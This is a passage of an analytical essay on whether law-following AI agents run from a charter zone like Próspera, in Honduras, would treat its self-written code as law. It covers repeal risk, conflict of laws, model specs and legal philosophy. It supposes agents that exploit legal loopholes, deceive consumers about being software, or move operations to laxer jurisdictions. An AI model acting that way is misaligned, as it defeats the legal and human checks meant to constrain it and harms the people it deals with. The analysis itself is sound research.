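- The buyer discounts future money at 10% a year, close to the 9.37% that the promoter's valuers used.

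If *p* is the yearly chance of repeal, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% a year, that is 59% for five years and 35% for ten. The average time until repeal is 1/*p* years, which here is ten. If repeal takes effect only after a delay of *d* years, the zone lasts *d* years longer on average, and it is still running after *n* years as long as no repeal came in the first *n* − *d*.

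The treaty might also deter some repeals. The table shows what happens if the treaty cuts the yearly chance of repeal to 5%, and includes a much less stable host for comparison.

| Situation | Yearly chance of repeal | Delay | Average operating life | Still running after 5 years | Still running after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% | none | 10 years | 59% | 35% |
| Delay only | 10% | 4 years | 14 years | 90% | 53% |
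| Deterrence only | 5% | none | 20 years | 77% | 60% |
| Delay and deterrence | 5% | 4 years | 24 years | 95% | 74% |
| Unstable host, with delay | 25% | 4 years | 8 years | 75% | 18% |

The award has no column because it does not make the zone last longer. A 40% chance of $300 million is worth $120 million on average. Discounted over eight years, that is about $56 million on the day of the repeal, before legal fees. The buyer can expect to recover a little more than a quarter of its investment, but not its power to make rules.

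The buyer in the example might profit from losing the zone if it won a much larger award. The promoter is claiming almost ten times what it says it has invested. At the same ratio, the buyer would claim about $1.96 billion, and its claim would be worth some $366 million on the day of the repeal. An investor would be content with that, but a buyer who wanted a place to run AI agents would still have to find another one.

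The best protection for that buyer depends on how long it needs to last. Deterrence extends a zone's average life more than delay does, but delay improves the odds of surviving five years more, raising them from 59% to 90%. A buyer who expects AI to have lasting effects within a few years might therefore accept an unstable host country, as long as it acts slowly. On these assumptions, a zone has a three-in-four chance of lasting five years even in a country with a 25% yearly chance of repeal.

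The numbers are illustrative. The real chance of repeal jumps after elections instead of staying level. Four years of delay are also worth less than four ordinary years, since banks and registries may refuse to deal with the zone during them. And a determined government could end the delay quickly by cutting the zone's power supply or arresting its officials. A promoter with no treaty claim to hold the authorities back should expect a shorter delay.

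### The claim and the Honduran budget

A claim's power to deter a state depends partly on how large it is relative to what the state can pay. Honduras's 2025 budget was about 430 billion lempiras, or about $16 billion at late-2026 exchange rates. The promoter's original claim of $10.775 billion was two-thirds of that, and The Intercept put the claim at roughly a third of the country's GDP. The present claim of $1.63 billion is about a tenth of the budget, or perhaps 5% of GDP. A finance minister could not ignore a claim of that size, but Honduras could probably pay it over several years.

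The tribunal may also award much less. To reach $1.63 billion, the valuers first estimated that Próspera would be worth about $2.7 billion if it succeeded. They then multiplied the value of its first phases by a 69.8% chance of success, and the value of a later expansion by a lower 48.7%, because the expansion depends on the earlier work. The 69.8% comes from US statistics on how many firms in property leasing and company management survive for five years. That seems a poor guide to whether a new city in Honduras will attract the 60,000 residents that the promoter planned for its first phase on Roatán. If the chance of success were one in five and everything else stayed the same, the claim would shrink to roughly $550 million, or 3% to 4% of the yearly budget.

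### A richer buyer, or one with a powerful friend

Próspera's promoter was a start-up that had to raise money as it went along. A buyer with far more money could avoid part of Vernon's problem by paying the host over time instead of sinking its money at the start. Suppose it paid $100 million a year for as long as the zone's law stayed in force. A president who repealed the law on taking office would be certain to lose $400 million over a four-year term, and the budget would shrink at once. Under the treaty claim in the worked example, repeal would lead to an average bill of $120 million, which someone else would have to pay eight years later. Yearly payments therefore deter repeal much better than a treaty claim does. They would matter most to a very small country such as St Kitts and Nevis, whose economy is only about $1 billion a year.

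Under this arrangement, the host can threaten repeal every year and ask for more money. A payment on this scale would also become the main issue in local politics, and opposition parties might win votes by promising to end it or double it. Still, a host that came to depend on the money would probably pass whatever national laws the buyer asked for, leaving the buyer with little need for a zone.

Backing from a powerful state would also make repeal less likely, though it failed in Honduras. According to The Intercept, Castro repealed the law despite intense pressure from both parties in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lloyd Doggett, however, publicly opposed the promoter's use of arbitration against Honduras. Stronger support, such as a threat of tariffs or a defence agreement that covered the zone, might bring the chance of repeal close to zero.

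The buyer would then depend on its protector. The East India Company could defy the Mughal emperor but not Parliament, which was able to take the company over because it depended on British support. An AI company whose zone survived only because the US government protected it could ignore the host country's objections, but would find it very hard to run agents there that the US government wanted to stop.

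## Which law binds an AI system run from a zone

The third premise is that an AI operator's agents accept the zone's rules as their governing law. A zone that survives is useful to the operator only if they do. Courts face a similar question when an act touches several states. They answer it with connecting factors, which are facts that tie an act to a place, such as where a company registered, where someone acted, the owners' nationality and where the harm occurred. A court chooses the governing law after the event, whereas a law-following agent has to choose it beforehand, often within seconds.

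Take a company that sells online tutoring. Two US citizens own it, it registered in Próspera, and it runs an AI agent on servers on Roatán. The agent deals with people in Germany, in German. Suppose Próspera has approved permissive rules like those of the imagined zone, so agents may hide that they are machines, pool personal data without consent and run companies without a human director. The agent's work includes four acts:

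- A contract: it sells a subscription to a woman in Leipzig without telling her that it is software.
- A privacy breach: it passes her messages to other firms without asking her.
- A fraud: the owners tell it to invent an examination fee and collect it from her.
- A purely internal act: it appoints another AI agent as the company's only director.

### How courts choose

In a private dispute, such as one over a contract or an injury, a German court may apply foreign law. Two EU regulations, Rome I and Rome II, contain most of the rules for choosing which country's law applies. In a criminal case, however, a court applies only its own country's law, and decides whether that law covers the act. Several countries' criminal laws can therefore cover the same act.

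Parties to a contract can usually choose the law that governs it. The tutoring company's terms choose Próspera's code, and if the customer were a German business, that choice would mostly stand. The EU's Rome I regulation treats a territory with its own contract law as a country, which helps a zone like Próspera. But the woman in Leipzig is a consumer, and the company aims its service at Germany, so she keeps the German protections that no contract can waive, such as the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days. Lawyers call these mandatory rules. A few mandatory rules, such as trade embargoes, apply even between businesses, whatever law the contract names.

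Rome II excludes privacy claims, so a German court would use an older German rule. That rule applies the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted, probably Roatán here, unless the victim insists on the law of the place where she suffered the harm. EU data protection law would cover the company anyway, because it extends to foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU.

German criminal law treats a fraud as committed both where the deceiver acts and where the victim loses money, so German prosecutors could pursue the false fee. Honduran prosecutors could too, because national criminal law still applies in Próspera. Courts normally judge the appointment of a director under the law of the place where the company is registered, unless they look instead to where people actually run the firm.

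The owners' nationality matters least, because the law treats a company as separate from its shareholders. But the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and its sanctions on Cuba and Iran bind foreign companies that Americans own or control.

| Connecting factor | Contract | Privacy breach | Fraud | Internal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's registration: Próspera | Próspera's code | Próspera's code | Honduran criminal law | Próspera's company law |
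| Place of the act: servers on Roatán | Próspera's code | Próspera's code | Honduran criminal law | Próspera's company law |
| Owners' nationality: US | US law, but no particular state's | US law, but no particular state's | US federal criminal law | US law, but no particular state's |
| Place of harm: Germany | German law | German and EU law | German criminal law | None, since the act harms nobody in Germany |
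| Probable result in a German court | Próspera's code plus German consumer protection | German and EU law | German criminal law | Próspera's company law |

The entries for Próspera assume that its rules are valid law. If they are, a German court would accept the zone's law for the company's internal affairs and much of its trade with other businesses, but would give it little weight where an ordinary German suffers harm.

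### What "in the zone" means for software

A factory is in a zone if its building is. For an AI agent, "in the zone" could refer to its servers, the company that operates it, the people who own that company or the people it deals with. In the tutoring case, the servers and the operator are in Próspera, while the owners and the customers are not. The owners could quickly move the servers to Frankfurt and keep the company registered in Próspera, or move the registration and leave the servers where they are.

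European law mostly gives little weight to where a company's servers are. The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce treats an internet company as established where it carries on its business, not where it keeps the technology behind its website. Servers matter more in tax law. Under the OECD's guidance on tax treaties, a server that a company controls can count as a taxable place of business, though a website on someone else's server cannot.

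Agents complicate this further because they act through other people's machines. The tutoring agent may run on Roatán while it sends messages through an email service in Ireland and collects money through a bank in Germany. A human employee who telephones Leipzig from Roatán clearly acts on Roatán, because she is there. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the location of its servers, but its operator can copy it to another continent in minutes or run a thousand copies in several countries at once.

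### Four ways to build the agent

Suppose a developer builds the agent to follow only the law of the place where its operator is registered. The agent then sells the subscription without revealing that it is software, shares the woman's messages and appoints the new director. It still refuses to invent the fee, because fraud is a crime in Próspera too. Sharing the messages still puts the company in breach of German law, and a German regulator could fine it, but the agent's law-following design no longer prevents the breach.

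This design easily makes the third premise true, since registering a company takes little more than filling in forms, which the agent could do itself. Moving a business to a place with looser rules is normally legal, so a law-following agent told to cut the cost of compliance might propose the move. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) describes the general danger that an agent optimising for the letter of the law may pursue the nearest strategy that the wording does not block. Following the spirit of the law instead would take moral judgement, which in her view brings back the disputes about values that law-following was meant to avoid.

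If the agent follows only the law of the place where its servers are, it behaves the same way as long as it runs on Roatán. The third premise is true again, but this design costs the operator more because it needs enough computing power in the zone. Large services often shift work between data centres, which could change the governing law halfway through a conversation. The design would also help firms that never registered in the zone. A German tutoring company could rent servers on Roatán, and its agents would stop applying German privacy law even though the company remained bound by it.

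By contrast, an agent that follows the law of the place where its actions have effects tells the woman that it is a machine wherever German or EU law requires this, and asks before it shares her messages. It still appoints the software director, because that act has no direct effect outside the company. With this design, the third premise is false for dealings with people abroad.

The design has drawbacks that may tempt developers to avoid it. The agent has to work out where people are, and many hide their location. A public post has effects everywhere, so an agent writing about the Thai monarchy might have to obey Thailand's law against insulting the king, and following the strictest applicable law by default would make this worse. A place may also lack the power to regulate what reaches it from elsewhere, as The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI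 Policy* argues about US states. And the design protects people only as well as their own law does. If German law allows a firm abroad to buy up German competitors and replace their staff with software, the agent will help it do so.

A fourth option is for the agent to copy the courts and use a different factor for each kind of act. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from these established principles. The agent's behaviour would then roughly match the bottom row of the table, which makes the third premise true for internal acts and contracts between businesses, and mostly false for consumers and victims. But courts in different countries use different rules for choosing a law. A German judge and an arbitrator in Próspera might choose differently in the same case, so the agent would first have to decide whose rules to copy.

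### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, says models should follow the applicable law, which can vary with circumstances "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds on its models, which here is the company in Próspera. The woman in Leipzig is a user while she chats with the agent, and that brings in German law. Both locations are among the candidate places, but the document does not rank them.

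But if the agent emails her unprompted, she is neither developer nor user. Nor are the voters, journalists and officials who receive messages from the agents in the imagined zone. Every place that OpenAI named would then be in the zone. Because of the words "such as", a model may also consider where the recipients live, but it is not required to.

The two places date from the first version, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented in May 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts the company's rules against breaking the law among the "hard rules" that users and developers cannot override. A promoter therefore cannot delete these rules but may be able to change the law they refer to.

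OpenAI has updated the October 2025 text several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. The latest version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach to applicable law.

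Other parts of the 2025 text would hinder a promoter more than the rule about law does. They forbid models to write content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and neither a developer nor a user can lift that ban. OpenAI also promised not to allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". These limits do not depend on local law, so a zone's legal code cannot relax them. A model may still write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit producing political messages at scale.

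A promoter could avoid these limits by running a model on its own servers. OpenAI released two models that can be run this way in August 2025, for developers who want to customise them, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A developer that retrains a model can change its behaviour, including how far it complies with the law.

Anthropic relies less on law as a fixed boundary for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats the rule of law as one of many values Claude should weigh. It also encourages Claude to support checks on power even where no law requires them, partly because existing laws may not anticipate what AI makes possible. Claude might therefore object to something the zone's code plainly allowed, so a promoter would gain less by rewriting the law for it. The third premise is about agents that take the law as their limit, and Claude is not a law-following AI in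 that strict sense.

This protection depends on Claude's judgement, which is harder to predict than a rule. It may not cover every model, because Anthropic has built some for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution. Anthropic supplements the constitution with more specific guidelines, including some on legal advice. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects that it is unclear what sources these guidelines draw on or which of them take priority (Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). An outsider therefore can't easily tell whose law shaped the guidelines.

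### Which court should the agent predict?

Próspera's rules may not be law, since the Honduran Supreme Court held in 2024 that the statute behind them was never valid. An AI agent run from the zone, on the island of Roatán, therefore has to decide whether the rules are law before deciding whether they apply to a customer in Leipzig.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an AI agent to resolve unclear law by predicting how a court would rule than by relying on its own reading of the legal materials. Prediction ties the agent's decisions to a human institution with authority to interpret the law. An agent relying on its own reading might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal order. They admit that prediction has limits. For example, many rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to come before a court.

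A company's internal acts raise a similar difficulty. If the tutoring company's owners are happy with their software director, nobody may ever sue over the appointment, so the agent may have no real case to predict. It can still consider a hypothetical case, but it must then assume which court would hear it. Próspera has at least three possible courts, with different powers.

The zone's arbitrators, usually from the Próspera Arbitration Center, decide disputes over contracts and property. They could order the woman in Leipzig to pay for her subscription, or the company to refund her. They would probably apply Próspera's code without asking whether it is valid Honduran law, because many countries let the parties to an arbitration choose rules that no state has enacted. Their awards bind only the parties, and a German court could refuse to enforce one that violated basic principles of German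 law. The arbitrators cannot convict anyone of fraud or restore a statute that the Supreme Court has struck down.

The Honduran Supreme Court has the final say on what the country's constitution allows, and its judgment on the zones binds every other Honduran court. It ruled against Próspera by finding the zones unconstitutional, but left the position of existing investors unclear. It could reverse its position, as it did between 2014 and 2024, but the current justices' terms run until 2030. It will not decide whether the woman in Leipzig deserves a refund, and it has no power over what Honduras owes foreign investors under a treaty.

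The treaty tribunal decides whether Honduras broke its treaty promises to the promoter and its affiliates, and can award compensation if it did. It may have to interpret Honduran law to do so, but its interpretation would bind only the parties to that case. Even a complete victory for the promoter would not make the zone's code valid, because a state can owe compensation for abolishing a law without having to restore it.

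The agent's answer depends on which body's ruling it predicts. It will treat Próspera's permissive rules as binding if it predicts the arbitrators' ruling, but as void if it predicts the Supreme Court's, in which case it will look to ordinary Honduran law. If it predicts the treaty tribunal's ruling, it will learn how much Honduras might have to pay, but not whether the agent may share the woman's messages.

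One way to choose is to predict which body would hear the dispute, but this gives the operator too much control. A company that puts an arbitration clause in all its contracts chooses the body, and therefore the rules its own agents will follow. The method would also produce odd results. The woman could probably sue in Leipzig despite the clause, so the agent might treat the code as law for business customers but doubt that it is law for consumers.

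O'Keefe and colleagues mention a better approach, though for a different purpose. When a US federal court has to apply a state's law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it makes an *Erie* guess, a prediction of how that state's highest court would rule. The federal court does not ask which judge the parties would prefer. Próspera claims its powers under Honduran law, so the equivalent is to predict how the Honduran Supreme Court would rule. A German judge would probably do much the same, since German courts try to apply foreign law as the foreign country's own courts do.

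On this approach, the third premise fails for Próspera as things stood in December 2026. A German court might still enforce parts of the zone's code as terms the parties had agreed, much as it would enforce the rules of a chess club. But a contract cannot release a company from data protection law or create a type of company that Honduran law does not recognise.

Próspera registered the tutoring company under the same disputed powers. If those powers never existed, the company may not exist in law either, and a court might treat its American owners as partners who are personally liable for its debts. An agent built to follow the law of the place where its operator is registered would then have to determine whether it has a registered operator at all.

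### Hart's rule of recognition

An *Erie* guess works because everyone in the United States agrees which court is the highest in each state. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this kind of agreement as a practice, shared by officials in a working legal system, of identifying which rules count as law. He called it the rule of recognition. In a simple system, the rule might be that whatever the king enacts is law, while in a modern one it might rank a constitution above statutes and statutes above local rules. The rule of recognition exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who depart from it, and no higher rule makes it valid.

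Hart thought a legal system requires most people to obey the rules that its rule of recognition identifies as valid, and officials to accept that rule as a common standard. Próspera seems to meet both conditions on a small scale. Its companies follow the code, and its technical secretary, council and arbitrators treat the charter as the test of which rules are valid there. An agent that looked only inside the zone might conclude that it has a working legal system.

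Próspera describes itself as part of the Honduran state, and its rules draw their authority from the organic law, which drew its own from the constitution. The zone's own test therefore leads back to the constitution, and the Honduran Supreme Court, which has the final say on what the constitution means, has declared the organic law void. Próspera could avoid this by claiming an authority independent of Honduras, but it would then be claiming to be a state, and no other state recognises it as one.

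It is harder to say what Honduran officials now accept. Their behaviour has been inconsistent, as the July 2026 agreement with the zone's technical secretary and the September treason complaint against him showed. But the economy ministry did not accept the zone's code as law in that agreement, and Honduras's lawyers have told the treaty tribunal that the 2024 judgment is final. Officials seem to agree that the Supreme Court decides the matter, but seem somewhat reluctant to act on its decision.

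Hart discussed a case in which officials disagreed about the rule of recognition, the test for what counts as valid law. In the early 1950s South Africa's parliament passed laws to take Coloured voters off the common electoral roll, and the courts held them invalid. Parliament then set up a special court of its own members to overrule the judges, and the judges declared that court invalid too. Hart thought this could have gone on indefinitely, because each side was using a different test. During such a conflict there is no fact about which test is the rule of recognition, so an AI agent can only choose a side or refuse any act that either side considers illegal.

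Honduras has not reached that point, but it could. The official practice that Hart described would start to shift if ministries began to register Próspera's companies and collect taxes under its rules, and lower courts enforced its code despite the 2024 judgment. Hart observed that when courts settle fundamental questions about their own powers, "all that succeeds is success", meaning that officials accept the courts' authority only afterwards. A zone might gain acceptance in the same way. An agent that tracks official practice would then follow the zone's rules again, even if nobody had formally reversed the judgment.

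A promoter that wanted its agents to accept its legal code would do better to start with a grant that the host state's officials do not dispute. The Dubai financial centre's rules easily pass Hart's test, though its firms do not write them. A zone under the 2025 Act of St Kitts and Nevis would probably pass too, at least until someone challenged the Act in court. If a developer told its agents to treat a zone's rules as law for as long as the host state's highest court did, they would follow the developer's bylaws on Nevis and ordinary Honduran law on Roatán.

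## Whether rules written by an AI's own principal should count as law

On Nevis, a rule could be valid law even if the developer wrote it for its own AI agents to follow. Whether the agents should defer to it depends on the reasons for requiring AI to follow the law.

### Why law rather than values

A developer that wants to limit a loyal agent can give it moral principles or tell it to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues use an episode from early 2024 to illustrate the trouble with moral principles. Google had adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and the generator then depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Some critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into everyone's software. O'Keefe and colleagues find this worry reasonable because developers are a small and unrepresentative group. They argue that in a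 republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. In the United States, a bill must pass two chambers with different electorates, and independent judges can strike down the law.

Kolt and colleagues attach a similar condition when they trace law's legitimacy to public processes. They say this holds "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law", where people can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries.

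The workshop proceedings published by Lawfare list three further advantages of law over morality: law comes from a short list of recognised sources, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about it. A promoter's code could have all three, since it can be published on one website, run to thousands of pages and come with its own arbitrators. A rulebook written by an AI developer could have them too, so these advantages alone give little reason to prefer law to company policy. The case for law-following therefore rests mostly on legitimacy.

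### The argument against self-written rules

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes him and observes that programmers are starting to give up this authority as agents act more independently. Law-following design would also take some of it away, by making agents answer to rules that their owners did not make. A promoter that writes its own code gets that authority back. The argument has three steps:

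1. Law constrains a principal only if someone else can impose a rule that the principal does not want, or repeal one that it wants to keep.
2. Where a promoter writes the code, nobody else can do this.
3. An agent that obeys the code therefore gives none of the protection that justified law-following.

The first step rests on a point Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign who can repeal a law can escape it at will, so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

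The second step is too strong for a real zone. Próspera's promoter needs other people's votes to pass a rule, and the Honduran Congress can try to abolish the whole regime. But abolishing it is much blunter than amending one rule on AI, and the promise of legal stability was supposed to stop Congress from doing either.

The conclusion is also slightly too strong. A promoter that has to publish its rules gives up some secrecy. Próspera's *Statements on Key Issues* says that the zone publishes its regulations and resolutions and opens monthly council meetings to the public, so a journalist could read a permissive AI code before any agent relied on it. A private instruction to an agent would leave no public record. Amending a code also takes time, though perhaps less in future if, as Kolt expects, AI agents write and interpret law as well as obey it. The agents that follow a promoter's code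 might then also draft its amendments.

### Where the line falls

The first step can be tried on five kinds of rule:

| Rule | The agent's principal | Who makes the rule | Who else could impose an unwanted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company by-laws | The company | Its directors and shareholders | The legislature and courts |
| Delaware company law | A company registered there | The state legislature | The legislature, or Congress |
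| Dubai financial-centre law | A bank in the centre | The ruler of Dubai | The ruler |
| A ZEDE's code | The promoter | Mostly the promoter's trustees | The zone's oversight committee, if it objects, or Congress |
| An absolute ruler's decree | The ruler | The ruler | Nobody |

A company's by-laws don't pose a problem because they cannot override other law. If a company adopted a by-law letting its staff deceive customers, the deception would still be fraud. An agent that follows by-laws is just following its principal's instructions.

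A company that registers in Delaware chooses to be governed by Delaware company law, but it doesn't write that law. Delaware's legislators listen to such companies, which supply a large share of the state's revenue. But Delaware company law mainly governs relations between directors and shareholders, and local law still covers wages and pollution wherever the company has a factory.

Dubai's law has no democratic origin, but it would restrain an agent working for a bank because the bank cannot change it. It would hardly restrain an agent working for the ruler, who can change it. A developer therefore can't rely only on a list of acceptable places, because the agent also has to know whether its own principal controls the rule.

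In a ZEDE such as Próspera, a clinic unrelated to the promoter would be subject to the code as law made by others, much as a bank is in Dubai, unless the clinic had proposed its own regulations. For the promoter, the code resembles a set of by-laws, except that it replaces much of the law other people made instead of adding to it.

This suggests treating the promoter's restrictions differently from its permissions. Suppose the promoter's code forbids agents to lend money, which national law allows. The promoter's agents can safely obey, since a company may hold itself to a stricter standard than the law requires. If the code instead lets agents hide that they are machines, that permission should count for no more than an order from the promoter. The agent should then look for a rule on disclosure made by someone else, starting with the host state's ordinary law.

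For an absolute ruler's AI agent, international law would be the only law independent of its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues end their article by warning that, without law-following AI, the ultimate ruler may be whoever commands the largest army of AI henchmen, and a footnote to the warning quotes Thomas Paine's remark that "in absolute governments the King is law". If Paine was right, designing agents to follow the law would do little under an absolute ruler, because an agent that obeyed every decree would behave much like a henchman.

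Ordinary governments also write the rules they live under. A British prime minister with a firm majority can get almost any statute through Parliament. But voters can replace the majority, and judges whom the prime minister did not choose will interpret the statute, so other people can impose a rule the prime minister does not want, though it may take them years. The American president is a harder case, because the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a duty to deploy law-following agents would intrude on that authority. If government agents had to accept every interpretation the president issued, the president could loosen the limits on them much as a promoter could in a zone.

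### Consent by contract

Defenders of private cities have a strong reply, which is that their residents have consented to their government and most citizens of states have not. Tom W. Bell, the law professor behind one version of freedom cities, argues in *Your Next Government?* that consent comes in degrees. Express agreement justifies more than the implied agreement of someone who merely stays put, which in turn justifies more than a guess about what people would accept. By this measure most states do badly. David Hume made a similar complaint in 1748, comparing people who supposedly consent by not emigrating to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

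In *Free Private Cities* (2018), the German entrepreneur Titus Gebel describes a city where each resident signs a contract with the company that runs it and pays a fixed yearly fee. The contract lists what the company must provide, and the company cannot change it alone. Independent arbitrators hear disputes.

A contract like Gebel's partly answers the objection to self-written rules. The promoter cannot change its promises to a resident without the resident's agreement, and a law-following agent should refuse to help it break them. This answer is weaker where people agree in advance to whatever rules the city may adopt later, because they are then accepting the city's authority more than any particular rule. Próspera's residency agreements fall in between, since they protect some residents from later changes.

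The other half of the reply is the right to leave. Próspera says that "Freedom to leave keeps governance accountable". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Exit can discipline an organisation that needs its customers, but it can also remove the people most likely to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railways did not need their money because the state covered the losses. He also noted that Latin American rulers had often been glad to see their opponents go into exile.

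A zone might resemble the railways if most of its income came from companies whose AI agents dealt with customers abroad. Losing a few hundred residents would then cost it little money and might leave fewer people to object at council meetings. The freedom to leave would therefore put less pressure on the promoter than it does in a city that depends on residents' rent and taxes.

Consent also covers only the people who gave it, which leaves out a zone's neighbours.

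### Crawfish Rock and the Garífuna

Crawfish Rock is a village of a few hundred people beside Próspera's site on the north coast of Roatán. Some accounts describe the villagers as mostly Garífuna, but Hasemann Lara, who did research on the zone in 2022, describes them in *Tragedy and Speculation in Honduras* as mainly Black English-speaking people, a separate group from the Garífuna. The villagers became the zone's neighbours without signing a contract with it.

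The two sides disagree about what the village was told. Próspera says it notified the municipality of Roatán in late 2019, received welcoming letters from the mayor and the governor, and then held a town hall meeting where over 80% of the households permanently registered in Crawfish Rock signed a resolution welcoming the project. Venessa Cárdenas, vice-president of the village council, says in Öku-Büro's *Auf dem Plan ist Crawfish Rock ausgelöscht* that the zone took the villagers by surprise. According to PBI Canada's *PBI Honduras accompanies ARCAH at Crawfish Rock meeting* (2024), they first heard of a charter city there in 2020. In a press report reposted by IRTF Cleveland, an American solidarity group, a resident named Connor says, "They deceived us big time."

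Próspera's representatives have pointed to a document from June 2019 with 49 signatures. That date is hard to reconcile with a town hall held after the notices of late 2019, so there may have been two documents. The numbers are more consistent, since 49 signatures would represent over 80% of a village with up to 61 registered households if each stood for one household. The wording matters more than the count, because agreeing to a building project does not amount to agreeing to a new lawmaker next door. PBI Canada reports that the document called Próspera a "real estate and community development project" and gave no further detail.

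Erick Brimen, the promoter's co-founder, called an assembly in the village in September 2020, during the pandemic. VICE's *Foreign Investors Are Building a Hong Kong of the Caribbean* reports that police cut him off while people shouted "go away". Human rights activists said he was trying to make up for a missed consultation, which Honduran law required before the project began.

Próspera says that it complies with Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a treaty on consulting indigenous and tribal peoples, but that its outreach was a "good neighbor" policy and not a legal duty. Jerry Sabio, the Garífuna mayor of La Ceiba, said nobody had consulted him about Satuyé, Próspera's mainland site. VICE's *Five Black Men Have Been Missing for a Year* reports the company's reply that it had informed the public through newspaper and radio advertisements, and that the law required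 no further consultation because the land was private.

The company is right that the convention places the duty to consult on governments. But the duty applies when a government considers laws or administrative measures that may directly affect a people, regardless of who owns the land. Giving a neighbouring company its own legal system is at least arguably such a measure. If it is, Honduras breached that duty by not consulting the village.

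The villagers also feared losing their homes. According to a report reposted by IRTF Cleveland, Próspera's website once showed drawings of three stages of expansion that appeared to include the centre of the village. A clause in the law seemed to allow expropriation for such purposes. El Faro's *Under Xiomara Castro, Honduran Garifunas Receive JOH-Style Military Eviction* mentions reported pressure on residents to sell. Próspera says that its charter, a council resolution and a regulation of the oversight committee (CAMP) all forbid expansion by expropriation, and that it would support writing the ban into national law.

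Two of those three protections came from the zone itself. Villagers who relied on the council's resolution would be depending on a body in which they had no vote. The national ban would therefore have been worth more, and Próspera deserves some credit for backing it.

The villagers of Crawfish Rock had no vote in the zone and could influence it only through Honduran politics. A video of the September assembly spread widely and made the zones a national controversy. A year later, in an election in which the villagers could vote, Hondurans chose a president who had promised to abolish the zones.

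### Four tests an agent could apply

A developer that accepted the argument against self-written rules would still need a test that an agent can apply. The simplest is whether the host state enacted the rule. Próspera's code would fail this test. On Nevis, zone laws would pass, but zone bylaws would fail because no legislature has to approve changes to them.

A legislature can enact a law without giving the people it affects any say. In 2000 the Honduran Congress created Punta Izopo National Park. The park overlaps with land that the Garífuna community of Triunfo de la Cruz claims (University of Arizona, *Punta Izopo National Park*). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights criticised the lack of consultation in a 2015 judgment. *Madre tierra, padre mar* (Pérez, 2026) counts four judgments by the court that now oblige Honduras to restore Garífuna land rights. *Gobierno de Nasry Asfura irrespeta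 Sentencia en favor de la comunidad garífuna* (Pérez, 2026) reports that one community still faces threats of eviction after winning its case in 2025.

An agent applying the enactment test has to judge governments less than it would under the other tests, but it still has to judge them sometimes. In June 2009 the Honduran army put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress swore in a replacement whom almost no other government recognised. An agent trying to identify the host state's law would have had to decide whether that Congress and the new president had the authority to make it.

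A second test is whether the rule-maker is independent of whoever benefits. It gives the right result for the imagined zone, where the company that wrote the code also runs the agents, and for the bank in Dubai. But a health ministry both writes health regulations and deploys agents that work under them, and under a strict version of the test those agents should ignore the ministry's rules. The test can also pass a rule it should fail, as when a legislature formally votes for a bill that one company drafted and paid for.

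Applying it would require the agent to investigate political influence. Tercera Información reports that venture capital funds led by people such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman have backed Próspera. Altman runs OpenAI, so an agent built on an OpenAI model might have to decide whether its own developer's chief executive had an interest in the rule.

Under a third test, an agent disregards any rule that falls below a minimum standard of basic rights. In 1935 Nazi Germany stripped Jews of citizenship through a validly enacted statute, and an agent applying this test would refuse to help carry it out. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic drew some of Claude's early principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the test is designed to catch atrocities, so it will miss most of what contributes to gradual disempowerment. Most of the imagined zone's code would pass. Pooling personal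 data without consent may violate the right to privacy, but no human rights treaty requires a company to have a human director.

Here the agent would also be judging the content of laws. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States protects it as free speech, and each country can cite a basic right in support. The agent could defer to human rights courts instead of interpreting the rights itself, but these can be slow. The judgment on Triunfo de la Cruz came fifteen years after the Honduran Congress created the park. Kolt and colleagues list how to treat unjust or oppressive laws as an open question for the field.

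Finally, an agent could ask whether the people a rule affects had a say in it. This test best fits the complaint from Crawfish Rock. It would also cover La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that indigenous leaders there objected to a planned "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park". They said the company behind it, New Land LLC, had presented the project without first consulting their communities.

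Taken literally, the test would reject most of the world's law. Foreigners in Dubai cannot vote, yet its banking rules protect their deposits. American interest rates affect people in Mexico, who have no say over them. The agent would also have to settle disputes of fact, such as what 49 villagers understood when they signed a document in 2019. It would have to decide which governments listen to their people well enough, and few governments would license an agent that judged them this way.

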